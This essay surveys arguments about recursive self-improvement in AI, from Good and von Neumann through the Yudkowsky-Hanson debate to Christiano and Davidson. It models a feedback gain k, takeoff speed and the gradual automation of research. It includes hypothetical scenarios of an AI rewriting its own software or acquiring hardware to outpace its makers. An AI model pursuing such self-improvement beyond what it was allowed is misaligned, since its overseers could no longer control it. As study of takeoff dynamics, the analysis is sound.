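# What automated program and model optimization shows about thresholds for recursive self-improvement

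## What recursive self-improvement is and what a threshold for it could mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself, or builds its successor, and the improved version then helps make the next improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. Programs that improve other programs have existed for decades, and since 2023 language models have also been rewriting code, including some of the software they run on. These systems raise the questions of whether a system needs some minimum ability before it can usefully improve its own design, and whether there is a further threshold past which its improvements sustain themselves.

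Writers disagree about how much the term "recursive self-improvement" should cover. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published in November 2026, gives the common meaning as the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term much more widely, even when people still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* includes "a compounding feedback loop" in its definition. Only the wide usage suits a question about thresholds, because the degree of automation and whether the gains compound need to be measured rather than settled by definition.

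### The loop

The loop has three parts: a design, an improver and an evaluator. The design might be source code, a circuit layout or the weights of a neural network. The improver, which can be a program, a model, a team of engineers or a mix of these, proposes changes to the design. The evaluator, such as a test, a proof or a benchmark, determines whether each change is kept. For example, if the design is a program that sorts lists, the improver might reorder a few of its instructions. The evaluator then runs the old and new versions on a thousand lists, checks that the outputs agree and times both versions. If the new version is correct and faster, the next round starts from it. The loop is recursive when the design includes the improver.

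Many self-improvement loops go wrong at the evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls the evaluator the one bottleneck that recurs everywhere, since "better" only means better according to some evaluator. The survey ranks evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's opinion of its own work, and reports that the gains researchers have demonstrated follow the same order.

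*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows that noise alone can make a design appear to improve substantially. Suppose an improver makes 99 proposals, none of them better or worse than the original, and the loop keeps a proposal whenever its noisy test score beats the current best. On average, the loop will accept about four proposals, and the final design will appear to have gained two and a half standard deviations of the noise, although its true gain is zero. The calculation assumes independent errors, which are rare when every candidate is tested on the same items, so it is only a reference point. A rising score is weak evidence of improvement until someone tests the final design on tasks that weren't used to select it.

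### Four kinds of improvement

People use "self-improvement" for at least four different achievements. Picture a coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run programs.

- It halves the running time of a customer's database. It has improved some other object, and is no better at anything than it was before.
- It finds a cheaper way to run its own model, and now gives the same answers in half the time. It has improved its own speed.
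- It rewrites its own instructions and tools, and then solves programming problems that used to defeat it. It has improved its own ability.
- Starting from the same design and with the same budget, the new version finds larger improvements than the old version found. It has improved its ability to improve.

Only improving the ability to improve is distinctively recursive, though other improvements can contribute to it. A faster agent gets through more proposed changes in a day. Whether a more able agent proposes better changes depends on how closely its ordinary work resembles the work of redesigning it. A chess program that gets better at chess is no better at writing chess programs. A coding agent is a less clear case, because redesigning it is partly a coding task. The link still needs evidence, since the central finding of *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of such agents,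 is that building stronger agents does not necessarily mean building stronger ways of improving them.

Compilers clearly show the difference between speed and ability. A compiler translates human-written code into instructions a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes that program faster or smaller. Suppose an engineer writes an optimizing compiler in the language it compiles, then runs it on its own source code. *recursion magic*, a 2008 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that the new compiler runs faster but applies exactly the same optimizations as before, because compiling must not change what a program does.

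The ability to edit its own improver is not enough for a system either. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) arranges recent work as a progression, from searching for better artifacts under a fixed loop, to agents that modify themselves, to systems that revise the process behind the modifications. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO had reached the last stage by the 1980s. It worked from rules of thumb and could rewrite even the rules that rewrote other rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Then, as *recursion magic* recounts, it stopped making progress, even though Lenat had been helping to prune its rules.

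It is hard to tell whether an improver has become better, because in a running loop the improver and the design change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two starting designs, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver will gain 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B, so if an early improver happens to work on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good even though the two are equally good. A swap test avoids this problem by running both improvers from identical starting points, on the same budget, and comparing what they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 studies that claim a better improver, of which 4 made this comparison. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) calls for the same kind of proof in robotics, where extra trials, extra computing power or human input could each be mistaken for a better improver. Most published claims of this kind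 are therefore unproven, though they may be true. A loop can also deliver real and repeatable gains even if its improver never changes.

### The gain per round

Suppose an improver does get better. What matters next is how much further improvement one unit of improvement makes possible in the following round. Call that number k. If the opening round yields one unit of gain, the next yields k units, the one after that k², and the total is

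1 + k + k² + k³ + …

With k = 0.5, the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and never passes 2. For any k below 1, it approaches 1/(1 − k). With k = 1.1, each round adds 10% more than the round before, and the total grows without limit.

| k | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 50 | no limit |
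| 1.1 | 6.11 | 1,164 | no limit |

After five rounds, a system with k = 0.9 stands at about 4 and one with k = 1.1 at about 6, a gap that a noisy benchmark could easily hide. After fifty rounds, the second figure is more than a hundred times the first. A short experiment therefore does not reliably show whether k is above or below 1. There is also no reason to expect k to stay constant. Improvers tend to find the easy changes early, so k may start above 1 and fall below it.

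Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, took k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in small steps. At each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, until k passed 1 and the count kept climbing. Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had given the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

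So the same k can go with very different speeds, depending on how long a round takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes this point about AI, where a round may last months if it means training a new model. If rounds cannot get shorter than some fixed minimum, ability may still grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite in finite time.

Yudkowsky uses the pile as an illustration and says he intends no argument by analogy. An AI system might work around an obstacle, whereas uranium does not rearrange itself to get around a control rod. The choice of units is a more awkward problem, because k depends on it, and anyone reporting a figure for k needs to specify what it measures. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so the same history of chess programs looks linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of winning. If the gains in rating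 points are constant, k is 1 when measured in rating points and above 1 when measured in odds. Scores on a benchmark that stops at 100% will level off even if the system keeps improving.

### Two thresholds

The entry threshold is the lowest ability at which the benefits of a system's changes to its own design outweigh the harm they do and the resources they use. It depends as much on the evaluator, which tests the changes, as on the improver, which proposes them. With a reliable evaluator, an improver that guesses blindly can reach the threshold, provided that one guess in a thousand is good and rejecting the other 999 takes little time and compute. A far more intelligent improver may fail if the evaluator is poor, because harmful changes are accepted. The intelligence a system needs to improve itself should therefore vary with the task.

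The self-sustaining threshold is the point at which each gain brings at least an equal further gain, so that k is 1 or more. A system can pass the entry threshold and never reach the self-sustaining one. *recursion magic* gives the example of an optimizing compiler that searches for speedups until its time runs out. It compiles itself and becomes 20% faster, so it can do 20% more searching in the same time. On the generous assumption that speedups grow in proportion to searching, the next version is 24% faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8% faster, and later versions approach a limit of 25%. Each gain brings a further gain one-fifth as large, so k = 0.2, and the compiler stays below the self-sustaining threshold even though it has usefully improved itself.

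Progress can still feel dramatic when k is below 1. If researchers supply one unit of progress from outside, the loop turns it into 1/(1 − k) units, or ten units when k = 0.9. But progress would end soon after the researchers stopped contributing.

Faster progress over time also does not show that k has reached 1. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" when a system helps build a successor that is better at the next step, either because it makes a similar improvement with less work or because it makes a larger one with the same resources. Progress can speed up without recursive gain if each comparable advance takes more work than the last but the total amount of work grows faster still. Sunehag cites the code-hosting site GitHub, which reported 7.38 billion commits, or saved changes to code, in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

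Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would pass from roughly human research ability to far beyond it. Both thresholds affect it. If the entry threshold is low, AI starts contributing to its own design early and in small amounts, so people see a long build-up. If it is close to human research ability, the contributions start late and could be large from the outset. The pace after that depends on k. Below the self-sustaining threshold, progress is still paced by the supply of researchers and chips from outside. Above it, the loop's own improvements can set the pace, limited by how long each round takes.

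### Why the record of older programs matters

Engineers have long been building partial versions of the self-improvement loop, though much of the debate about takeoff has relied on thought experiments. Compilers are the oldest of these partial versions. A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest instruction sequence that does the same job as a given one. A supercompiler runs a program on partly unknown inputs and builds a simpler program from the traces. Neural architecture search automatically searches through possible designs for neural networks.

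Decades of measurements on these systems show how large the gains were, what resources the search used and, in some cases, what happened when people ran the program on its own code. These results are evidence about self-application, but they are limited because the systems are narrow and their goals fixed. An optimizing compiler is not allowed to change what a program does, so when its gains level off, the cause may be its fixed task rather than a general law about self-improvement. Language models are much less narrow, but their record is short. Of the papers that Chen, Wang and Qu collected, 74% appeared in 2026, and nearly all concern improvement against a fixed external evaluator.

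### Three views and what divides them

Yudkowsky named three ranges of k. With k far above 1 there is an "intelligence explosion", which matches the view that growth becomes explosive past a threshold. With k slightly above 1 there is "intelligence combustion", in which self-improvement speeds up gradually, much as the world economy has grown by reinvesting its output. With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which returns fade before growth can run away. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to fast takeoff. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how observers of the same AI-assisted research disagree about whether it is the start of Good's feedback loop or something more mundane.

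They differ on five factual questions. Do the gains from applying a system to itself compound, or does the system reach a fixed point, a state that another round leaves unchanged? How fast does search run out of worthwhile changes? Is there a minimum ability below which a system cannot improve its own design? Do improved improvers make better improvements than the ones they replaced? And do the returns to AI research outpace its rising difficulty? Economists summarize this last comparison as a returns ratio, r.

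## The view that growth becomes explosive past a threshold

On this view, a self-improving system's gains shrink and die out unless its ability is above some threshold. Past that threshold, each gain makes possible another at least as large, and the system soon becomes far more capable than its makers. The mathematician John von Neumann put this idea forward in 1949, before AI was a field, in lectures on machines that build other machines.

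### A critical size for machines that build machines

Von Neumann began with two observations that seemed obvious but conflicted. The first was that a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes. It apparently has to be, because a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and the rules for assembling it. Complexity should therefore decrease with each generation. The second was that today's organisms descend from much simpler ones, so some parents must have had offspring more complicated than themselves.

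Von Neumann proposed a critical size for machines that build other machines. Below it, construction is "degenerative", and every machine builds something simpler than itself. Above it, construction "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine building others that are more complex and more capable. By complexity he meant the ability to do difficult things, though he thought even a crude count of parts would show the effect. He guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the critical size, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

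He supported the idea with a three-part design. A constructor, A, reads a coded description and builds whatever it describes. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions. A controller, C, first has B copy the description, then has A build a machine from one copy, and finally attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. None of the three can reproduce alone, but if the description is of A, B and C together, they produce a second trio with its own description, which can repeat the process.

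If the description also includes a further machine, D, a trio that lacks D will build a successor that has it, so a machine has built something more complicated than itself. But somebody had to write the description of D, and von Neumann accepted that a description is as complex as the thing it describes. Within the design, new descriptions come only from random errors. An error in the part describing A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile, while an error in the part describing D produces a changed D that later generations inherit. Any improvement therefore arises by chance, and the design has no test for it other than survival.

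In a manuscript of 1952–53, von Neumann listed five questions about automata and promised a firm yes to the one about whether they can copy themselves. The last question was whether construction can progress from simpler to increasingly complicated types, and from less to more efficient ones. He promised to answer that only "to some extent", because nobody had defined efficiency precisely. According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, this was the question he cared about, since crystals copy themselves without ever growing more complex.

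*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) later formalized part of the idea. It assigns each entity a "generation rank" and proves that a threshold rank exists and that in most cases offspring rank strictly below their parents. However, its standard of success requires only that offspring can reproduce as well as their parents did, without any improvement.

The word "explosive" also suggests faster growth than von Neumann's definition requires. A lineage in which every machine has exactly one more part than its parent satisfies the definition, but the number of parts grows only linearly with each generation.

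### From better designers to better designs

Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, replaced the size of a machine with its intelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
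4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, leaving human intelligence far behind.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He thought ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what design principles they would use.

Step 3 is reasonable. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best its human designers could manage, and it designs better than they do, then it should be able to design a better machine. There is a small gap, because teams build machines and the definition only requires the machine to beat any one person. Step 4 has a larger gap. Each machine could design a better one, as step 3 requires, but if each gain is half the previous one, the total levels off. Good's argument gives a sufficient condition for crossing the entry threshold, but it doesn't establish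 whether k is 1 or more.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was more specific about what a program would need. In a passage from September 1966, reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, Minsky wrote that the program must understand, at least crudely, how it solves problems, and must have an evaluator, meaning a way to tell when a change has made it better. He judged that the programs of the day were "not quite smart enough" and could only improve programs much simpler than themselves, which is von Neumann's degenerative case again. He predicted that "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, but in that passage he gave no argument that it would be rapid.

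### A level of learning with no ceiling

By the 2000s AI researchers had spent half a century trying to build programs that taught themselves, but the programs kept reaching a point where they stopped improving. Some researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was impossible in principle, and called the belief in it the bootstrap fallacy. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether they were right, or whether there is a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Hall called this level "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can.

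Speed and the ability to reproduce are both different from universality. A human-level mind running a thousand times faster could write a book in two or three hours, but it would still hit the same ceiling. If people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can presumably build another, but it doesn't follow that it can build a more intelligent one.

Hall gives three arguments against universality. First, no known mind has it. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build a chimp-level AI, and humans do not experience runaway self-improvement. Second, general learners in AI have never learned much, and capable learners have stayed inside a predefined area. Lenat's EURISKO came closest before it stalled. Third, a learner that learns quickly must start with a bias, meaning strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions limit what it can find.

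Hall also gives three arguments on the other side. First, Ray Solomonoff proved that a certain ideal method of prediction will find any regularity in any data. No computer can fully carry it out, but nothing seems to stop programs from approximating it ever more closely. Second, evolution searches and builds on what it finds, as the stalled programs did. By the same logic it should have stopped at single-celled life, but it didn't. Third, Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, yet by Hall's account their technology barely changed for 100,000 years. Hall thinks only a difference in kind can explain such a large gap between their results and ours.

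Hall finds the scientific community the most persuasive case. Science shows no sign of an upper bound on what it can learn, even though individual scientists forget, grow set in their ways and die. Hall suggests that the average individual may be just below universality and the community above it. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140, roughly what Hall thinks research requires, might take off.

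Although Hall's argument supports a threshold, it led him to expect a slower takeoff. He thought unlimited feedback would not begin until there was a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. That prediction was wrong, which matters because programming is the skill most useful for self-improvement.

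The scientific community is also better evidence that growth has no upper limit than that it becomes explosive. Hall describes the community's history as an exponential trend. Exponential growth can continue without limit, but each doubling takes as long as the last, and science has taken centuries to reach its current state.

### Folding a process in on itself

Yudkowsky asked what shape the growth curve would take, and compared it to the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. The reaction levels off while k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, is below 1, and keeps growing once k exceeds 1. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Someone who knew nothing about neutrons and extrapolated from the first 56 layers would have had no reason to expect the 57th to behave differently.

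Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) expresses this view as an equation. It starts with a process whose output depends on time, y = F(t), and makes it depend on its own accumulated output instead, so that dy/dt = F(y). In its deliberately unrealistic example, chip engineers are software running on the chips they design. Here y is the research time the engineers have lived through, and F(y) is the chip speed that this much research produces. Faster chips make the engineers think faster, so research time accumulates at the rate F(y).

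If chip speed doubles with every 18 months of research, the first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the second takes 9 and the third 4.5. The whole infinite series fits inside 36 months. In continuous form, with F(y) = eʸ, the equation is

dy/dt = eʸ, so e⁻ʸ dy = dt, and y = −ln(C − t),

which goes to infinity at the finite date C. Yudkowsky does not believe in infinite computing, and notes that if chip design hits a wall, the folded process hits it too.

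With a logarithmic F, by contrast, folding helps a little but growth does not become explosive. The equation becomes dy/dt = ln y, and y grows roughly as t ln t. If the engineers start at speed 1, which means y = e, then after 1,000 units of time engineers who never speed up would have designed chips of speed 6.9, while engineers running on their own chips would have reached 9.0. After a million units, the figures are 13.8 and 16.6.

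| Speed reached after research y | Speed over time without folding | Speed over time with folding |
|---|---|---|
| ln y | ln t | about ln t + ln ln t |
| √y | √t | t/2 |
| y | t | eᵗ |
| y² | t² | infinite at a finite date |
| eʸ | eᵗ | infinite at a finite date |

(The table leaves out constants that depend on the starting point.)

In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky conceded that if returns are sublinear, the folded process will be slower than the original. By his own equation, he conceded too much. Sublinear returns prevent an explosion, but folding still speeds up the engineers as long as they run faster than they did at the outset.

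Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in the same debate, that a process folded in on itself should either flatline or blow up, and that a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. The table is evidence against this claim. With square-root returns, speed rises linearly, and every power of y between zero and one gives growth that neither stalls nor runs away, so a wide range of laws would allow a gradual takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson objected at the time that factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating. The equation supports his objection, but whether growth becomes explosive depends on F, which the equation does not specify.

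Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that F is steep enough. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not require exponentially more evolutionary effort. People then developed agriculture, science and computers, but could not use them to improve their own brains. An AI could improve itself by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It also measures time rather than effort, and conditions may have happened to favour intelligence in the later period. The point about self-improvement is stronger, because humans did lack that ability, but this also makes human history a poor guide to how fast an AI would improve itself.

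*Sustained Strong Recursion* also suggests a useful test, which is to boost one input to a process and see whether its rate of progress changes. Yudkowsky guesses that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, chips might double every 17 months instead of every 18. A commenter replied that nobody could design modern chips on decade-old machines, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel would just use more of them. Neither had measurements. If the guess is right, better computers did speed up chip progress in 2008, but only very weakly. The engineers who run on their own chips, by contrast, would work 64 times as fast if given hardware six doublings ahead.

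The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) models the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled design effort applied to the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the "crossover", the system's own work is the main source of its further improvement. Optimization power then rises with the system's ability, and if recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with ability, the two cancel out and growth is linear.

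A system can pass the crossover before it reaches the self-sustaining threshold. When k is below 1, the loop supplies a fraction k of the progress and people supply the rest. At k = 0.6, the system produces 60% of its own improvement and is past the crossover, but progress still dies out soon after people stop contributing. An AI company could therefore truthfully report that AI does most of its research while k is still below 1.

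### Self-knowledge as the threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), the most recent attempt to locate the threshold, draws on von Neumann and Minsky. It proposes that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it is capable of introspection, meaning that it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and fix its faults.

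Zhang and colleagues build on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Kleene proved that, for any computable procedure that turns one program into another, some program behaves exactly like the version of itself that the procedure produces. A program can therefore contain and use its own source code without an infinite regress. The simplest case is a quine, a program that prints its own text. It works much as von Neumann's trio does, with one part storing a description and another both copying and acting on it. Zhang and colleagues choose a more ambitious procedure, which simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and then modifies the code. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program does all this to itself.

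Three of their results bear on thresholds.

The first is that a program of this kind can reach any source code through a finite series of self-modifications. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that goes through all possible strings until it reaches the target. For a target only 100 bits long, that could take more than 10³⁰ steps. The proof also depends on being able to choose the modifier, since a program whose built-in modifier changes nothing would never reach any other source code. The theorem therefore shows which programs can be reached. Most of them are worse than the starting program, and the search used in the proof does not favor better ones.

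The second result, in the other direction, is that any finite system that can deliberately rewrite every part of itself must contain a description of itself and the machinery to expand it. This assumes that nobody gives the system its own code and that the system computes its own edits. These assumptions exclude many cases, including a coding agent that opens its own source files on a disk and evolution by random mutation. Zhang and colleagues place blind mutation in von Neumann's degenerative regime, although von Neumann used mutation to explain how machines above the critical size could change.

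The third result is that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether a change is an improvement. This follows from Rice's theorem, a standard result about what programs can determine about other programs. An evaluator can still be right about many particular changes, and engineers rely on such evaluators every day.

The threshold is still a conjecture, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and they leave open whether the change there would be sharp or gradual. They find no evidence that current language models have the complete self-access their definition requires.

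### Why copying does not imply improving

Von Neumann's critical size and the introspection threshold share a weak step. Each identifies something a system needs in order to copy, describe or rewrite itself, and then treats it as the point where improvement takes off. The quine is a counterexample to that inference. It fits on one line of Python, it has complete access to its own description, and it will never improve anything. (It is so short because the Python interpreter does most of the work, which also shows how much the size of such a threshold depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.)

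Universality has the same problem. A universal constructor can build any machine somebody can describe, including machines much better than itself, just as a universal computer can run any program, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But neither has a way to find the good ones. Finding them takes an improver that proposes promising changes without using too many resources, and an evaluator that can recognize those changes.

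A system can pass von Neumann's threshold for self-copying and still improve extremely slowly. Reliable copying with heritable errors allows small gains to accumulate, as they did in the evolution of complex organisms. But life passed the threshold more than three billion years ago and remained single-celled for most of the time since then.

Hall's version avoids this mistake by defining universality as the ability to improve without limit. But the definition no longer helps anyone find the threshold, because the only way to tell whether a program is universal in this sense is to watch whether it stops improving.

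### What the view predicts for weak optimizers

People who hold this view expect compilers, automated searches and early AI programs to make a gain or two when applied to themselves and then stall, because they are weak optimizers. Yudkowsky compares a compiler that optimizes itself to somebody who buys a single bond and spends the interest, and wrote in 2008 that most AIs would not take off either. The long record of self-improving programs that levelled off is therefore consistent with the view, but it provides little support, because anyone who thinks returns always fade would have predicted the same thing.

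People who hold this view also disagree about where the threshold is. Von Neumann looked for it in the number of parts, and Minsky in a program's understanding of itself. Good's argument starts with a machine smarter than any human, and Hall thought it would take a community of artificial scientists. Because the threshold isn't agreed on, a defender can always reply that a system that stalled had not yet passed it.

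The view makes a prediction about systems nearing the threshold that could more easily be proven wrong. As k approaches 1, each unit of outside help yields much more total progress, rising from 2 units at k = 0.5 to 100 at k = 0.99. If there is a self-sustaining threshold and optimizers are approaching it gradually, stronger optimizers should get larger total gains from the same human effort and take more rounds to level off. If they level off after about as many rounds as weak ones and gain no more from each unit of help, then greater ability is not bringing systems closer to the threshold.

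## The view that self-improvement speeds up gradually

People already design AI systems, and they can keep doing whatever parts of that work AI does badly, so machines can take over the job one piece at a time. Those who expect a gradual takeoff think the speed-up will likewise be spread over years and many organisations, and will start long before any system can redesign itself unaided. The threshold view, by contrast, usually pictures an AI working alone on its own design.

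### Tools that improve tools

Hanson made the economic case for this view in a series of 2008 blog posts, which appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He was arguing against Yudkowsky, who expected a "fast, local increase in capability", according to a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant that one AI would pull far ahead of everything else.

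Hanson noted that loops of improvement contribute to growth all the time. People use one tool to improve another, and the chain often leads back to the first. Better steel makes better lathes, for example, which make better steelworks. Occasionally a set of tools improves together very quickly, but these bursts usually run out. Hanson counted only three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. So the fact that AI can help improve AI is weak evidence that growth will explode.

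His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart was working with one of the century's most powerful inventions, and he understood its potential years before almost anyone else. Yet the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

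Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved the project, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he applied the same idea to intelligence, which he regards as a large collection of tools, none fully general. If he is right, no single discovery will let one system get far ahead of the rest. Small insights also spread between firms, which copy each other, share standards and buy parts from the same suppliers. This narrows the gap between the best firm and the others.

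Engelbart's failure is only one case, and Yudkowsky explained it differently. He argued that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next step. Engelbart's tools improved the engineers' documents but not their brains. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson granted that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in the world. But he thought one more factor was unlikely to cause an explosion, because dozens have come and gone over the last few million years and growth has jumped only three times.

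Three events are not much to extrapolate from, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that it is unclear what rule of inference connects them to the next one. Hanson also expects a fourth jump. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicted that it would be "more dramatic than" the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with human-level machine intelligence as a likely cause. He later guessed that the transition would take roughly a decade, which is gradual only compared with a transition that takes days.

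By 2022 Hanson thought events had given the rival view little support. In *Foom Update* he observed that the best AI systems were only slightly ahead of the second and third best, and that they had done "basically zero" self-improvement. The second point is now out of date, because language models have begun to rewrite some of the software they run on.

### Understanding of code comes in pieces

Tim Tyler, who had worked on automated refactoring tools, argued in the 2008 debate that machines had been gaining an understanding of code for decades, in thousands or even millions of tiny steps, with no sign of a sudden gain. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. To rename a variable safely, a tool must work out which uses of the name refer to the same thing. To move a block of code, it must also identify which values the block reads and changes. Compilers need similar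 information before they can delete or reorder instructions.

Another commenter replied that people wrote all those steps, so the history of refactoring shows how fast human programmers add to a machine's understanding, not how fast a machine would add to its own. Gradual inputs can also have abrupt results, as in Fermi's pile.

*The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* suggests why the results might be gradual too. It assigns a separate S-shaped curve to each category of work involved in building a better AI. At first, AI is too weak to help. Then each unit of intelligence put in yields more than one unit of improvement, until further improvements become hard to find. If there are many categories of differing difficulty, AI will cross the threshold for helping with each one at a different time, and the combined effect could look smooth. But if most categories require about the same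 ability, these small thresholds will merge into a large one.

### A mediocre improver comes first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that self-improvement will speed up gradually, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. So before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. Researchers will use the mediocre one because even modest help is valuable, and it will speed up the research that leads to its successor. By the time the excellent system arrives, weaker systems will already have been speeding up research, and many of the easy improvements will have been made.

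To check who was right, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. Even a slow takeoff would therefore bring the fastest growth in history, and AI would transform the world well before the most powerful systems existed.

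Yudkowsky replied that the argument establishes the order of the stages but not how long each one lasts. The mediocre improver might come a month or an hour before the excellent one. He also pointed to the huge difference in behaviour between a nuclear pile with k = 0.999 and one with k = 1.001.

He is right about the missing dates, but the arithmetic of the pile supports Christiano more than it seems to. After 100 rounds, a loop with k = 0.999 has gained about 95 units in total, and one with k = 1.001 has gained about 105. Even after 1,000 rounds, the totals are 632 and 1,717. If a round takes months, nobody would notice when k crossed 1. How fast k rises therefore matters more than whether it crosses 1, because an abrupt takeoff requires k to go well past 1 within a few rounds, or the rounds to be very short.

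In 2022 Christiano added that k had probably passed 1 already. He was counting the whole research effort, including people, in which discoveries lead to better tools and further discoveries. This loop is slow but speeding up, so he would forecast takeoff by extrapolating the pace of research led by people. Yudkowsky counts only the AI, so the two can disagree about whether k has reached 1 even if they agree on all the facts.

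### How a smooth rise in automation can end in fast growth

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His model measures progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling either one counts the same.

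Davidson guessed that automating all tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Rising human investment could roughly triple effective compute each year, which would close that gap in about eight years. But AI would do more and more of the research along the way, speeding up work on algorithms and chips. That would increase effective compute, which would allow more automation.

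Suppose a research project has ten jobs that a team must do one after another, each taking a month. If AI cuts the time for five of the jobs to almost nothing, the project takes about five months, so research goes twice as fast. If AI does this for nine jobs, the project takes about one month, and research goes ten times as fast. In general, automating a fraction f of the work in this way makes research about 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

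| Share automated (f) | Length of a ten-month project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 1.25 |
| 50% | 5 months | 2 |
| 75% | 2.5 months | 4 |
| 90% | 1 month | 10 |
| 95% | 2 weeks | 20 |
| 99% | 3 days | 100 |

Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, and so does going from 90% to 95%. This may also help explain Engelbart's disappointment. If handling documents took up a tenth of his team's time, even perfect tools for it would have made the team only 11% faster.

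Now let the speed-up feed back into automation. Suppose people working unaided would raise the automated share by ten percentage points a year, and so would take eight years to get from 20% to 100%. With AI's help, the share rises at the rate

df/dt = 0.1/(1 − f),

and the time to get from 20% to f is 5 × [0.8² − (1 − f)²] years. Going from 20% to 50% takes nearly two years. Going from 50% to 90% takes 1.2 years, and the last tenth takes 18 days. The whole crossing takes 3.2 years instead of eight, so automation makes it 2.5 times as fast. Davidson's simulations, which include far more detail, gave about the same factor.

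In this example, the share rises continuously and follows the same rule throughout, but most of the acceleration still comes at the end. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to skiing down Mount Everest, which can be gradual, continuous, fast and terrifying at once.

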